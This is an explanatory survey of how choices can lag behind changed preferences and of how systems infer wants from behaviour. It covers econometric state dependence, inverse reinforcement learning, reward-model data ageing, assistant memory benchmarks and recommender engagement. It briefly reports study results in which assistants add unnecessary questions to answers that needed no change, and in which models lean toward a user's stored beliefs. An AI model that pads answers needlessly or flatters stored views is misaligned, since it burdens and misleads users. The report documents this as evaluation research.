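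Real events often have two effects at once, as replacing a payment card does. Moving house, for example, changes people's setting and also makes them reconsider their arrangements.

The top row is also harder to establish than the others. A drop to 27% is evidence of a particular cause, whereas staying at 90% throughout only means that nothing the observer tried made a difference. She would behave the same way if she didn't trust the message about prices, or if her habit depended on being hungry rather than on the day being Sunday.

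One person's response is also weak evidence. If the woman registers with B, that favours inattention over a taste for A by about 7 to 1, and if she registers with A, that favours taste by about 3 to 1. Testing many customers gives firmer figures, but only for the group. If half of them like A and the other half are inattentive and prefer B, about 58% will register with A. The same share could register with A if every customer slightly preferred it.

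### State dependence and differences between people

Labour economists have faced the same problem. People who were unemployed last year are more likely to be unemployed this year. This may be because being unemployed makes people less employable, or because some people are more prone to unemployment than others. A temporary jobs programme can have lasting benefits only in the first case.

*Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) distinguishes true from spurious state dependence. State dependence is true if an otherwise identical person without the same past experience would behave differently now. It is spurious if the past only seems to matter because it reflects lasting differences between people that the researcher hasn't measured.

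He explains this with urns. Each person draws a ball from an urn every period, and we can let red mean an order from A and black an order from B. If people's urns contain different mixtures and everyone puts the ball back, a person's past draws help to predict the next one but don't affect it. If each red draw adds more red balls to the urn, past draws do affect the next one, much as repetition builds a habit. A fixed cost is like adding red balls only at the start of a run of red draws and removing them when the run ends. For the woman whose favourite service keeps changing, someone replaces some of the balls at random, whatever she draws. Her recent draws then predict the next one better than old draws do, but still have no effect on it.

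Differences between people can easily be mistaken for inertia. Suppose half the households in a street order from A 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, regardless of what they ordered last week. When their orders are pooled, 82% of those placed after a week with A go to A, compared with 18% of those placed after a week with B. A softmax model that assumes everybody has the same taste would give a switching cost of 1.5, although no household has one.

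To avoid this mistake, the observer needs records of the same people over time and a model that accounts for differences between them. Heckman used American survey data from 1968 to 1970 to study married women's employment. Among women aged 45 to 59, recent work seemed to make current work much more likely, with a coefficient of 1.46. When he allowed for persistent unmeasured differences between the women, the coefficient fell to 0.136. For women aged 30 to 44, he found no reliable effect of recent work. He also found that the unmeasured differences faded over time, as they would if people's tastes or circumstances drifted.

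Including a person's last choice in a model may not make up for leaving out unmeasured differences between people, though some modellers hope it will. When Heckman included recent work but left out these differences, the model forecast the older women's employment from 1971 to 1973 worse than a model that left out both. The same could happen to an assistant whose choice model adds a bonus for the current option but assumes that all users have the same tastes.

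Heckman's distinction does not separate lagging choices from current ones. Switching costs, inattention and habit all produce true state dependence. So does a taste acquired through use, like the heavy coffee drinker's, but her choices don't lag. An outdated belief can also look like a lasting difference between people. If the woman never learns B's prices, she will go back to A after every week with B, just as she would if she liked A better.

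### Repeat purchases in the supermarket

Shoppers tend to buy the brand they bought last time. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, asked whether this is true state dependence in packaged consumer goods, meaning that the earlier purchase itself makes the repeat purchase more likely. They had to rule out lasting differences in taste and temporary changes in taste that persist from one purchase to the next.

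A model that allows for lasting differences between shoppers needs a flexible description of how tastes vary. If it assumes that tastes follow a bell curve but shoppers fall into two camps, the last purchase will partly reveal which camp a shopper is in, and the model will wrongly count this as inertia. One way to check is to shuffle the order of each household's purchases and estimate the model again. Shuffling removes any effect of one purchase on the next but leaves the household's overall tastes intact, so any inertia that remains is an error.

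Price discounts can help test for changing tastes, for the same reason that the van breakdown did. Someone who buys a brand because it is discounted probably hasn't come to like it more. If changing tastes cause repeat purchases, people should return less often to a brand they bought on discount than to one they bought at full price. If the purchase itself causes them, the discount should make little difference.

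Dubé and colleagues found that inertia remained when they controlled flexibly for differences in taste, and that persistent changes in taste did not explain it. They then compared three possible causes: past purchases might make people like a brand more (loyalty), or shoppers might stay with a brand because looking at others takes effort (search) or because they are still learning how good the others are (learning). They concluded that their data fit loyalty but not search or learning.

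If loyalty means people have come to like the brand more, these shoppers' choices don't lag. But psychological habit wasn't one of the three causes, and a shopper who picks the usual margarine without thinking would look much like one who had grown fond of it. To tell them apart, the observer would need something like the changed setting in the table above.

A household's first recorded purchase also reflects earlier ones that the observer can't see. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2020), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, showed that common ways of handling this give biased estimates even when the records are fairly long. They report that the estimated state dependence can be wrong by a factor of 2 to 2.5. Their correction treats the household's initial state as another unknown and assumes that prices and choices had already settled into a stable pattern.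 That assumption is plausible for established supermarket products, but less plausible for a household whose circumstances changed just before the records began, which is when choices are most likely to lag.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

The tests so far involve collecting more or better data. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no amount of behavioural data can determine what someone wants without further assumptions.

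They describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all her biases, mistakes and limitations. Her policy π = p(R) is what she would do in every possible situation. They assume that the observer already knows π completely, so he can't learn anything more by watching her. His task is to split π into p and R.

The first step of the argument is that every reward function R fits, because there is always a planner p that ignores R and produces π anyway, so that p(R) = π. The woman might love A, love B or hate all groceries, as long as the observer assumes that her wants have no effect on her orders.

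An assistant therefore can't guarantee to serve her well. Suppose each service is worth between −1 and 1 to her. If the assistant always orders from A, she could lose 2 a week, because A might be worth −1 and B worth 1. Choosing by coin toss limits the expected loss to 1 a week, and no other policy guarantees a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general result that, for any policy, some reward function makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

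A natural response is to prefer simple explanations, since a planner that ignores all rewards seems contrived. The second step of the argument is that this doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together, and give three absurd explanations that are nearly as short as any explanation can be:

- She wants nothing, and her planner just carries out π.
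- She gets a reward of 1 whenever she does what π prescribes, and she maximises it.
- She loses 1 whenever she does what π prescribes, and she always picks the action she likes least.

The absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation that fits. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour has 1,000 lines. Any explanation that fits can also reproduce her behaviour, by running the planner on the reward, so it can't be much shorter than 1,000 lines. The absurd explanations consist of those 1,000 lines plus a few more. Including running time in the measure of simplicity doesn't rule them out either.

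Choosing the simplest explanation also can't tell us whether she wants something or wants to avoid it. For any explanation (p, R), another of about the same length reverses both what she wants and how she acts on it.

In the third step, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a reasonable explanation, one that people would accept as a fair account of her wants and biases, is longer than the absurd ones. A reasonable explanation has to specify exactly how strong each bias is and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgements about rationality, which vary between cultures, between individuals, and in the same person over time. Finally, people have looked for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

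This step is the weakest. A reasonable explanation is long, but so is any program that reproduces everything a person does. If her behaviour comes from a brain that pursues goals imperfectly, describing the goals and the imperfections might be one of the shortest ways to reproduce it. Even then, the absurd explanations would be only slightly longer, and the one that gives her the opposite wants would be about the same length, so simplicity would do little to help the observer choose the right one.

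The five explanations of the grocery orders are a small example of the same problem. The interventions don't solve it, because the observer in the theorem already knows how the shopper would respond to all three. Suppose she registers with B when both services close her account, but otherwise keeps ordering from A. The table attributes this to a switching cost. She might instead like A better in ordinary weeks and B better in weeks when she has to fill in a form. No behaviour could refute this. We reject it because we don't believe that a registration form changes which groceries someone wants.

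### Assumptions that help

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for such beliefs about which wants are plausible and what counts as acting sensibly. People can't get these assumptions from observation alone. But people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so they must share many of these assumptions, and a machine could use them too.

Some evidence would come from how a person decides, as well as what she chooses. In one of their examples, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet, although he has been playing very confidently. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he will. She calls either way, but a programmer who could read her thoughts as code might see whether she was relying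 on the cards or on Bob's manner. Similarly, a log showing that the woman compared B's prices before ordering from A would be evidence against inattention. The observer would still have to assume that he understands what each step means.

Another approach is to start with tasks whose goals are known, as Reddy and colleagues did to learn people's beliefs. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people plan their moves around a grid of good and bad squares. Some of these people gave in to nearby rewards, some were too confident or too cautious about slipping, and others couldn't see far ahead. In one version, the network learned how a person planned from tasks with known rewards, then used this to infer rewards in new tasks. In the other, it started from the assumption that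 the person was close to optimal, which rules out the explanation that they want the opposite of what their choices suggest.

Learning how a person planned sometimes gave better results than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned inaccurately, and the harm from this outweighed the benefit of learning the person's biases. An exact planner with slightly wrong assumptions about the person did better.

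Both versions also assume that people plan the same way in similar tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption. It is especially doubtful when choices lag. If the woman shops for a charity with a fixed list, she may compare prices carefully because the job is new, then go home and reorder her own groceries without checking prices. Her behaviour in the known task would show that she can pay attention, but not that she does so on Sundays.

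Outside variation, such as the random reassignment of Medicare plans, avoids this problem because it affects the decision the observer cares about. The observer must still assume that the event didn't change what people want, but this is easy to accept for a random change of default.

### Choices with later consequences

When past choices affect later ones, a person who thinks ahead will take that into account. Economists study such decisions with dynamic discrete choice models, which are mathematically close to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Economists have worked out in some detail which parts of such a model must be known before the rest can be inferred.

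If people follow the softmax rule, their choices in state s determine only differences in value, as Rawat and Rust explain:

ln(P(a | s) / P(a′ | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′).

Here Q(s, a) again includes the later rewards that the person expects. The grocery example has two states, because her last order was from either A or B, and two actions in each state. Two numbers, one for each state, therefore describe her behaviour. The unknowns are four rewards, four beliefs about where the actions lead, and her discount factor γ.

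Suppose the observer knows γ and her beliefs p(s′ | s, a) about the next state s′. He still can't find the rewards, because if r explains her behaviour, so does

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ h(s′)p(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

for any function h. For example, let γ be 0.9, and suppose that every order from A gives her an extra benefit of 0.9 now but takes away 1 the following week. Since she values a loss of 1 next week at 0.9 today, the two cancel out and she orders exactly as before. The observer can't tell whether the benefit and the loss exist.

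Whether this matters depends on what he wants to predict. Both versions make the same prediction about what she would do if A raised its prices, because the benefit and the loss still cancel out. But if A is about to close, next week's loss may never come, so their predictions differ. Rawat and Rust describe similar results in which some predictions hold for every reward function that fits the data.

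The usual solution is to choose one action in each state, assume that its reward is known, and then calculate the other rewards. Lee and colleagues, who studied people reading serial fiction online, set the reward for giving up on a story to zero. If the assumed value is wrong, the calculated rewards will be wrong too, even though the model still fits the behaviour perfectly. For a subscription that is awkward to cancel, treating cancellation as worth zero would make the trouble of cancelling look like enjoyment of the service.

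If the observer doesn't know her beliefs either, he can't separate them from her rewards, as in the earlier example of B's prices. Most researchers therefore assume rational expectations, which rules out outdated beliefs. Rawat and Rust point out that newer IRL methods, which learn directly from recorded sequences of events without modelling beliefs, implicitly make the same assumption.

Researchers can sometimes infer beliefs from choices when they already know the goal. Professional tennis players presumably want to win, so Anderson and colleagues set the reward at 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form that beliefs could take, they inferred what servers believed about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. Rawat and Rust report that the players' mistakes seem to come from distorted beliefs. This method is harder to apply to everyday choices,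 because few of them have such an obvious goal.

Observing someone in two environments can also help. Cao and colleagues proved that this identifies the person's rewards, up to a constant, if actions lead to sufficiently different results in the two environments. But the person has to know how each environment works. Someone with outdated beliefs behaves in the new environment as if she were still in the old one, so the observer sees the same behaviour twice and may conclude that she wants something different in each. Rawat and Rust say relatively little work has yet examined whether poor choices come from false beliefs or from an inability to optimise.

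### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

No observer will have exactly the right model of how someone chooses. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. But in experiments with several biases and environments, and in an analysis of real human behaviour, the inferred rewards consistently improved as the model came closer to how people chose. The paper also gives an upper limit on the error that holds when the person's behaviour meets a mathematical condition (log-concavity).

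In the inattention model, the woman's 90% rate of staying with A implies that B is better by 1 if she reconsiders with a probability of 0.137 a week, but by 4.6 if the probability is 0.101. This small difference matters so much because at 0.101 she must be choosing B almost every time she reconsiders. When the probability is further above 0.1, a rough estimate is still useful. An observer who knows only that it is between 0.12 and 0.18 can conclude that B is better by between 0.2 and 1.6.

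## Reward models and assistants that remember

A system's data can lag behind the woman's choices, which can themselves lag behind her current preference, and the two delays add up. Suppose her household changes in January, she switches to B in May, and an assistant that learns from its records once a year catches up in September. The assistant is eight months late, four because she took time to switch and four because of its training schedule. Reward models and assistants with memory can have both delays, but most methods for keeping them up to date address only the delay between her choices and the system's data.

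### Giving recent choices more weight

A common remedy for old data is to count recent choices more heavily. If weights halve every ten weeks, an order n weeks old has weight 0.5^(n/10). The table shows how this weighting affects three records of the woman's orders. In all three, she would now choose B if she thought about it.

| Record | Share for A, equal weights | Share for A, weights halving every ten weeks |
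|---|---|---|
| 50 weeks at 90% A, then 20 weeks at 10% A | 67% | 30% |
| 70 weeks at 90% A | 90% | 90% |
| One active choice of B, then 20 passive orders from A | 95% | 98% |

In the first record, she adjusted as soon as her household changed, so the only lag is in the data. Equal weights give a utility gap of 0.7 in favour of A, while the halving weights give a gap of 0.9 in favour of B, which at least has the right sign. In the second record, she never adjusted, so changing the weights makes no difference.

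The third record shows how the remedy can do harm. Suppose she compared the services carefully 20 weeks ago and chose B. A week later B's vans broke down, B passed her standing order to A, and the order has renewed there ever since. Her one active choice is the best evidence of what she wants, provided nothing relevant has changed since. But its weight has fallen to a quarter, while the 20 passive orders have a combined weight of about 11. The estimated gap in favour of A therefore rises from 3.0 to 3.8.

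### Old comparisons in reward models

Developers may spend months or years collecting the comparisons used to train a reward model. Standard training gives each comparison the same weight, whatever its age, so the model can favour an outdated answer. For example, Cyril Ramaphosa replaced Jacob Zuma as president of South Africa in February 2018, so annotators asked to name the president in 2017 were right to prefer the answer "Zuma". If 300 comparisons from 2017 favour Zuma and 100 from 2018 favour Ramaphosa, the Bradley-Terry model still gives Zuma a reward advantage of ln 3, or about 1.1.

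An early method for dealing with this came from Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*. They let the reward depend on time and multiplied each comparison's contribution to training by

γ^(T − t − 1),

where T is the present, t is when the annotator made the comparison, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With weekly steps, a γ of 0.933 halves the weights every ten weeks. If the 2017 comparisons have a quarter of the weight of the new ones, they count as 75 against 100, and the model now favours Ramaphosa by 0.3. Son and colleagues built this weighting into direct preference optimisation, a procedure that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

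They tested the method on simulated changes in preference. For example, one existing reward model labelled the older comparisons and a different one labelled the newer ones. The method did much better than ordinary training when preferences changed, and no worse when they didn't. But the simulated labels changed as soon as the preferences did. In March 2018, a human annotator who had missed the news would still have marked "Zuma" as the better answer, and the method would have given that recent mistake more weight than an older comparison.

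Weighting by age also assumes that everyone's old data have become equally unreliable. *PEARL* (2026) describes a method for cases in which only some users change. It uses prediction errors to decide what to forget. In one simulation, the preferences of 75% of users moved towards their opposite over three rounds and then settled. The method tried more options during the change, and by the tenth round it was 3.6 points ahead of a greedy method. However, prediction errors reveal a change only if the person's behaviour changes. The woman who keeps ordering from A is perfectly predictable, so no prediction errors would prompt such a method to forget anything about her.

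### Learning from a few examples and from response times

Retraining a reward model takes time, which adds to the second delay. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) avoid retraining by giving a trained network a few of a person's comparisons along with a new pair of answers. The network predicts her choice from these comparisons, so a developer can update its predictions by supplying newer ones.

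They proved that a simple version of this network stays biased for some people even with unlimited examples. The reason is easiest to see with two options. Counting a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice under the softmax rule is

average choice = tanh(gap / 2),

a curve that flattens out as it approaches 1. It is 0.46 for a gap of 1 and 0.96 for a gap of 4. The network can only multiply this average by a fixed number. If that number is right for a gap of 1, the network estimates the gap of 4 as 2.1, and predicts that the person will choose A 89% of the time when the true figure is 98%.

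Sun and colleagues prove this only for a very simple network, though they present it as a limit on what any network can learn from choices alone. The softmax rule itself gives a gap of 4 from a rate of 98%, if there are enough choices to measure the rate accurately.

Their solution is to add response times. People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. In the drift-diffusion model, evidence builds up unevenly towards one of two thresholds, and the person chooses when it reaches one. The average speed is the reward gap. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a version that gives the same choice probabilities as the Bradley-Terry model when one ignores the times. With suitable units,

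average time = tanh(gap / 2) / (2 × gap).

Dividing the average choice by the average response time gives 2 × gap, which removes the curve and lets a simple network find the gap. Sun and colleagues showed that using response times removes the bias in theory, and found that it improved predictions for both simulated and real decisions.

Response times are less helpful when choices lag. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the link between speed and strength of preference as complex, and habit is one reason to be careful about inferring one from the other. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, a habitual response starts closer to its threshold, so the woman may tap A's app almost at once. A system that relied on her speed would infer that she strongly prefers A. Passive choices, such as automatic renewals, have no response time.

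### Change or noise

When someone's answers do change, a system has to decide whether to follow them. Keswani and colleagues looked at this in their study of kidney allocation, in which members of the public changed their answers to repeated comparisons 6 to 20% of the time. Over up to two weeks, participants made 60 choices per session between patients described by eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children.

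The researchers used two measures to separate change from noise. They measured how consistently each participant answered the repeated comparisons. They also fitted a simple model to each session's answers and checked how often the models from different sessions agreed about new pairs of patients. If a participant applies the same rule erratically, the models should still agree even though the answers vary, but they should agree less often if the participant adopts a new rule.

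The researchers split the participants at the median of each measure. This gave 147 people who were stable on both, 153 who were unstable on both, 49 with an unstable model but stable answers, and 55 with unstable answers but a stable model. Models trained on a single participant's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For a language model trained on everyone's pooled answers, the difference was 5 points. In three of four tests, the individual models for people who were unstable on both also got worse as the training data aged.

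The two measures overlap, because 60 noisy answers also produce a noisy model. Their correlation was 0.65, so many of the 153 people may have been answering carelessly rather than changing their minds. Participants with stable answers relied on fewer features in later sessions, a clear trend that could mean they had worked out what mattered to them or that they were tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need people's reasons as well as their choices to tell such explanations apart.

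People's judgements of chatbot answers may be even less stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

Neither study could detect lag, because neither was designed to follow people through a change in their circumstances. Stable choices can still lag, since a person who kept applying an outdated rule would score well on both of Keswani and colleagues' measures.

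### When a memory expires

Assistants with memory store what a user tells them and draw on it in later conversations. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these assistants detect when a later remark makes a stored memory out of date. In one example, a user who cycles to work asks for advice on gear, then months later mentions breaking a leg playing basketball. The user probably can't cycle with a broken leg, so the assistant should stop suggesting bike routes, even though the second remark doesn't mention cycling.

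The benchmark contains 400 such cases. In half of them, both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later talks about setting up utilities in a new flat in Portland. In the other half, the new remark changes something that the old memory depends on, as the broken leg does. The researchers hid each pair of remarks in a long history of unrelated conversations, then tested the assistant in three ways:

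- **State resolution** asks directly about the old memory, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
- **Premise resistance** makes a request that takes the old memory for granted, such as a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day.
- **Implicit policy adaptation** makes an ordinary request that depends on the change, such as a commuting plan for the week.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the systems. LightMem is a memory system that works with an existing language model, and CUPMem is the researchers' own prototype.

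| System | State resolution | Premise resistance | Policy adaptation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 33.0 | 1.5 | 32.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| LightMem | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

The other language models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M2.5) scored between 2.6% and 14.6%. The other memory systems (Zep, LiCoMemory, A-mem and mem-0) scored between 5.1% and 8.3%. All the memory systems, including CUPMem, ran on GPT-4o-mini, which scored 8.7% on its own, so their results can't be compared directly with Gemini's.

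In most failures, the system had found the new information. LightMem retrieved the newer remark in 68% of the policy adaptation tests, but still gave the wrong answer in 79% of those cases. It rarely marked old memories as outdated, so it kept both the old and new versions. CUPMem avoids this by checking old memories whenever new information arrives. It then keeps, retires or replaces each one, or marks it as uncertain. It also checks related topics, such as commuting after an injury. This helped a great deal with false premises but much less with ordinary requests.

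In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) suggest a reason for the remaining gap. A list of weekend ideas can depend on the user living in Seattle without stating it, so a program that checks the claims in a draft finds nothing wrong. Their method starts from the facts that have changed and checks whether the draft fits each one. It scored 73.6% on the full benchmark, compared with 39.5% for the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, with retrieval alone. A version given all three questions about a case at once reached 87.9%, but the questions contain hints about each other that an assistant wouldn't normally have.

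The version with extra checking, which scored 73.6%, also rewrote 80% of answers in which nothing was out of date, mostly by adding unnecessary questions. A version that only made repairs scored 72.3% and rewrote 3% of such answers.

Other recent scores are hard to compare with these. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) reports 52.0% for a new method and 51.7% for CUPMem, well below CUPMem's original score. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns the harder half of the benchmark into a task in which an agent leaves a team and later returns. The paper's method scored 88.8% with Gemini-3-flash. But the new version is probably easier, because one baseline scored 70.3% with the same model, while the stronger Gemini-3.1-pro scored only 46% on the original cases.

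### Replacing, recording and forgetting

For simple facts, replacing the old value works much better than giving it less weight. *TEPA* (2026) compares the two on a test in which later facts contradict earlier ones. Replacement gave the right answer 89% of the time, compared with 51% for giving older facts less weight and 58% for keeping everything. But replacement can be risky when the new data are choices. If the woman told her assistant in spring that she wanted to move to B, a system that treated each order as an update would overwrite her statement the next time she ordered from A.

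*TRANSMEM* (2026) describes a system that stores the old preference, the new one, the reason and the date when a user's preference changes. It might record that someone who liked short solo workouts came to prefer outdoor exercise with others after joining a hiking group. On PersonaMem, a set of questions about users whose preferences change over long conversations, it scored 69.3% with the larger of two language models, and the next best system scored 64.4%. With the smaller model the scores were 56.8% and 53.1%, though the system did worse than several rivals on questions about users' latest preferences. It creates a record only when the user's messages reveal a new preference, so a user who hasn't adjusted to changed circumstances would leave no record of a change.

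Memory systems also need to forget more as conversations get longer. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, tested this with Memora, a benchmark of simulated conversations that last from a week to three months. It scores each answer by

max(0, share of valid items included − λ × share of outdated items used),

where λ is the fraction of the items being checked that are outdated. If a question has three valid items and two outdated ones, λ is 0.4. An answer that includes all five scores 0.6, although an ordinary recall test would give it full marks.

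The memory system MemoBase scored 69 out of 100 for recommendations over a week but only 46 over three months. Across six memory systems, the average penalty for using outdated information rose from 18 to 30 points out of a possible 300. The penalty fell for language models without a memory system, but only because the longer conversations no longer fitted into the models' input. Uddin and colleagues examined 25 bad recommendations from the best memory system and found that 16 came from failing to discard outdated information. For example, one user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the system still suggested a historical biography.

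An assistant should sometimes ignore a memory even when it is accurate. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models by giving them memories about a user and asking questions that those memories should not affect. For the median model, a memory from an unrelated part of the user's life distorted the answer in 53% of cases, and the answer leaned towards the user's stored beliefs or identity in 97%. The researchers searched for cases that made models fail, so these figures are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use. Still, they suggest that an assistant that remembers the woman thinks B is expensive might agree with her instead of checking the price.

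Users don't always want an assistant to use what it remembers about them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared answers to their own questions that a model wrote with and without their personal information. They preferred the answer with memory 39% of the time and the one without it 42% of the time. When the model was instructed to use memories whenever possible, the figures were 35% and 49%.

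### Users who have not adjusted

STALE, Memora and PersonaMem test whether a system detects that a user's circumstances or preferences have changed, but not whether it detects that the user has failed to adjust. PersistBench doesn't test either ability.

The outdated memory in STALE is false, because the user with the broken leg can't be cycling to work. But the woman still orders from A every week, so her order history is true. An assistant that passed all three of STALE's tests might know that her household had changed and still repeat her usual order when she asked for it, since her request contains no false premise.

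*HorizonBench* (2026) comes closer because its simulated users mention life events without stating how their preferences have changed, so the assistant has to work out the new preference. To decide how often such events should change preferences, the researchers collected 83,024 ratings from 160 people over 13 weeks. But if people's ratings lag behind the events in their lives, the benchmark may treat an old preference as current for too long.

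A direct test would need simulated users who keep their old routines after their circumstances change. The designer would know what each user now prefers, which real order histories don't show. The test would also need users who keep the same routine because they still like it, or an assistant could do well by questioning every habit.

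## Recommender systems

The woman with the weekly grocery order can switch to B at any time because both services are always available. On a video site or a social media feed, she mostly picks from what a recommender system offers her. The system bases its offers on her earlier clicks, so it can keep offering her things that match an interest she has lost, and she may keep clicking on them.

### How an old interest survives

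Suppose a user of a video site trained for a marathon last year and watched a lot of running videos. She has since run the race and moved to a house with a garden, and she would now rather watch gardening videos. She clicks on 60% of the gardening videos the site offers her and 20% of the running videos. Her record contains 980 clicks on running videos and 20 on gardening videos.

The site offers her 100 videos a week and divides them between the two topics in proportion to all her recorded clicks. In the first week, it offers 98 running videos and 2 gardening videos. She clicks on about 20 running videos and one gardening video, the site adds these clicks to the record, and the next week's offers are almost the same.

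| Years since her interests changed | Gardening's share of offers | Gardening's share of her clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 6% |
| 1 | 8% | 20% |
| 2 | 15% | 35% |
| 4 | 30% | 56% |
| 8 | 51% | 75% |

For more than three years, most of the user's clicks are on running videos, although she is three times as likely to click on a gardening video as on a running video when she is shown one. The recommendations lag behind her change in interests. This makes her clicks look as if they reflect outdated preferences, even though each week she picks what she wants from the videos on offer.

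The site could correct the mistake by dividing clicks by offers, which would reveal the rates of 60% and 20% within a few weeks. But this doesn't work for a topic it has never offered. If c is her chance of clicking on a gardening video, the probability of a particular record with k clicks from n offers is

cᵏ(1 − c)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

When n and k are both zero, this expression equals 1 for every value of c. The record fits someone who loves gardening and someone who hates it equally well, and more data about running videos won't change that.

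Giving recent clicks more weight works better here than it did for the grocery orders, because she has already adjusted. If the site used only the previous week's clicks, the odds of a gardening offer would triple each week on average, and after four weeks more than half the videos offered would be about gardening. But there is a 16% chance that she skips both gardening videos in the first week. The site would then have no recent gardening clicks and would never offer her another gardening video.

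The site's recommendations may also change what the woman likes. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* models people whose tastes drift towards whatever the system recommends, while the system assumes their tastes are fixed. Under some conditions the system still learns what people like, but if it rarely tries anything new, it can polarise their tastes. If a year of running videos revived the woman's interest in running, her clicks would show her current preference, even though the site had helped to create it. The paper also cites a 2014 study by Nguyen and others, in which film recommendations narrowed over time but the people who followed them still had a positive experience.

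### Automatic and considered preferences

So far, the woman has clicked only on what she wants. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, consider people who also click on things they don't want. The paper compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping the host would take it away.

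In their model, a user looks at one item after another. Her considered side, system 2, gets an average value v from each item while she is interested, and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item, she remains interested with probability q. With probability p, an item makes her automatic side, system 1, go straight on to the next one, whether or not she is still interested. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. On average,

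items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

net value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each line covers the time when she is interested. The second covers the time after that, when she gets nothing from the items but can't stop. The table shows what happens to a visit if v is 1.5 and W is 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items per visit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.900 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
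| Interesting for longer | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.900 | 0.800 | 14 | 1 |
| As moreish as she will accept | 0.900 | 0.833 | 15 | 0 |

A visit of 14 items can be worth 7 to a user or only 1, and which it is can't be inferred from the length of the visit. If the platform makes the feed steadily more moreish, her visits get longer until she realises that they are no longer worth it and stops coming. A platform designed only to make her happy could also mistake longer visits for better ones, as could a browser plug-in that reordered the feed on her behalf.

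Moreish content isn't always bad for her, because it may also be more enjoyable. If v rises by 0.4 for each unit of p, the net value of a visit increases from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and then falls.

Models of addiction include the effect of past use on later demand, but Kleinberg and colleagues leave it out, so in their model p doesn't depend on what she used to watch. In practice, running videos might stay moreish for her because she watched so many last year, even after v has fallen below W. Her visits would then be long because of an interest she no longer has. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that algorithms should infer the mental state behind people's behaviour, not just predict it.

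### Judging usefulness by return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose looking at whether people come back instead of how long they stay. They assume that moreish content brings people back soon or not at all, while useful content has a longer effect. In their model, a person's rate of visits at any moment is

μ + Σ (α₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂t)),

where the sum is over her past visits and t is the time since each one. μ is her basic rate of visits. α₁ is the average number of extra visits that a visit causes through moreishness, and α₂ is the number it causes through usefulness. Both depend on what she saw. The effect of moreishness fades at rate β₁, which is faster than β₂, the rate for usefulness.

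Suppose time is in days, β₁ is 4, β₂ is 1, and both α₁ and α₂ are 0.25. Just after a visit, moreishness adds 1 to her daily rate of visits and usefulness adds 0.25. A day later, moreishness adds only 0.02, but usefulness still adds 0.09. If the visit brings her back a day later, usefulness is more likely to be the reason. The method compares what she saw before quick returns with what she saw before later ones, and uses this to give each kind of content separate scores for moreishness and usefulness. The platform can then rank content by usefulness alone.

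Agarwal and colleagues proved that the two scores can be estimated separately from the data if β₁ and β₂ differ and some further conditions hold. In simulations, ranking by estimated usefulness gave users the most useful items available. Ranking by the sum of the two scores, a stand-in for ordinary engagement, gave users little more than half as much usefulness when moreishness and usefulness were even slightly opposed.

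All the users were simulated, and the method needs a lot of data. To test how the gap between β₁ and β₂ affects accuracy, the researchers used about a million visits by a single user, which would take 280 years at ten visits a day. They suggest pooling the records of similar people, but a platform that did this would learn less about each person.

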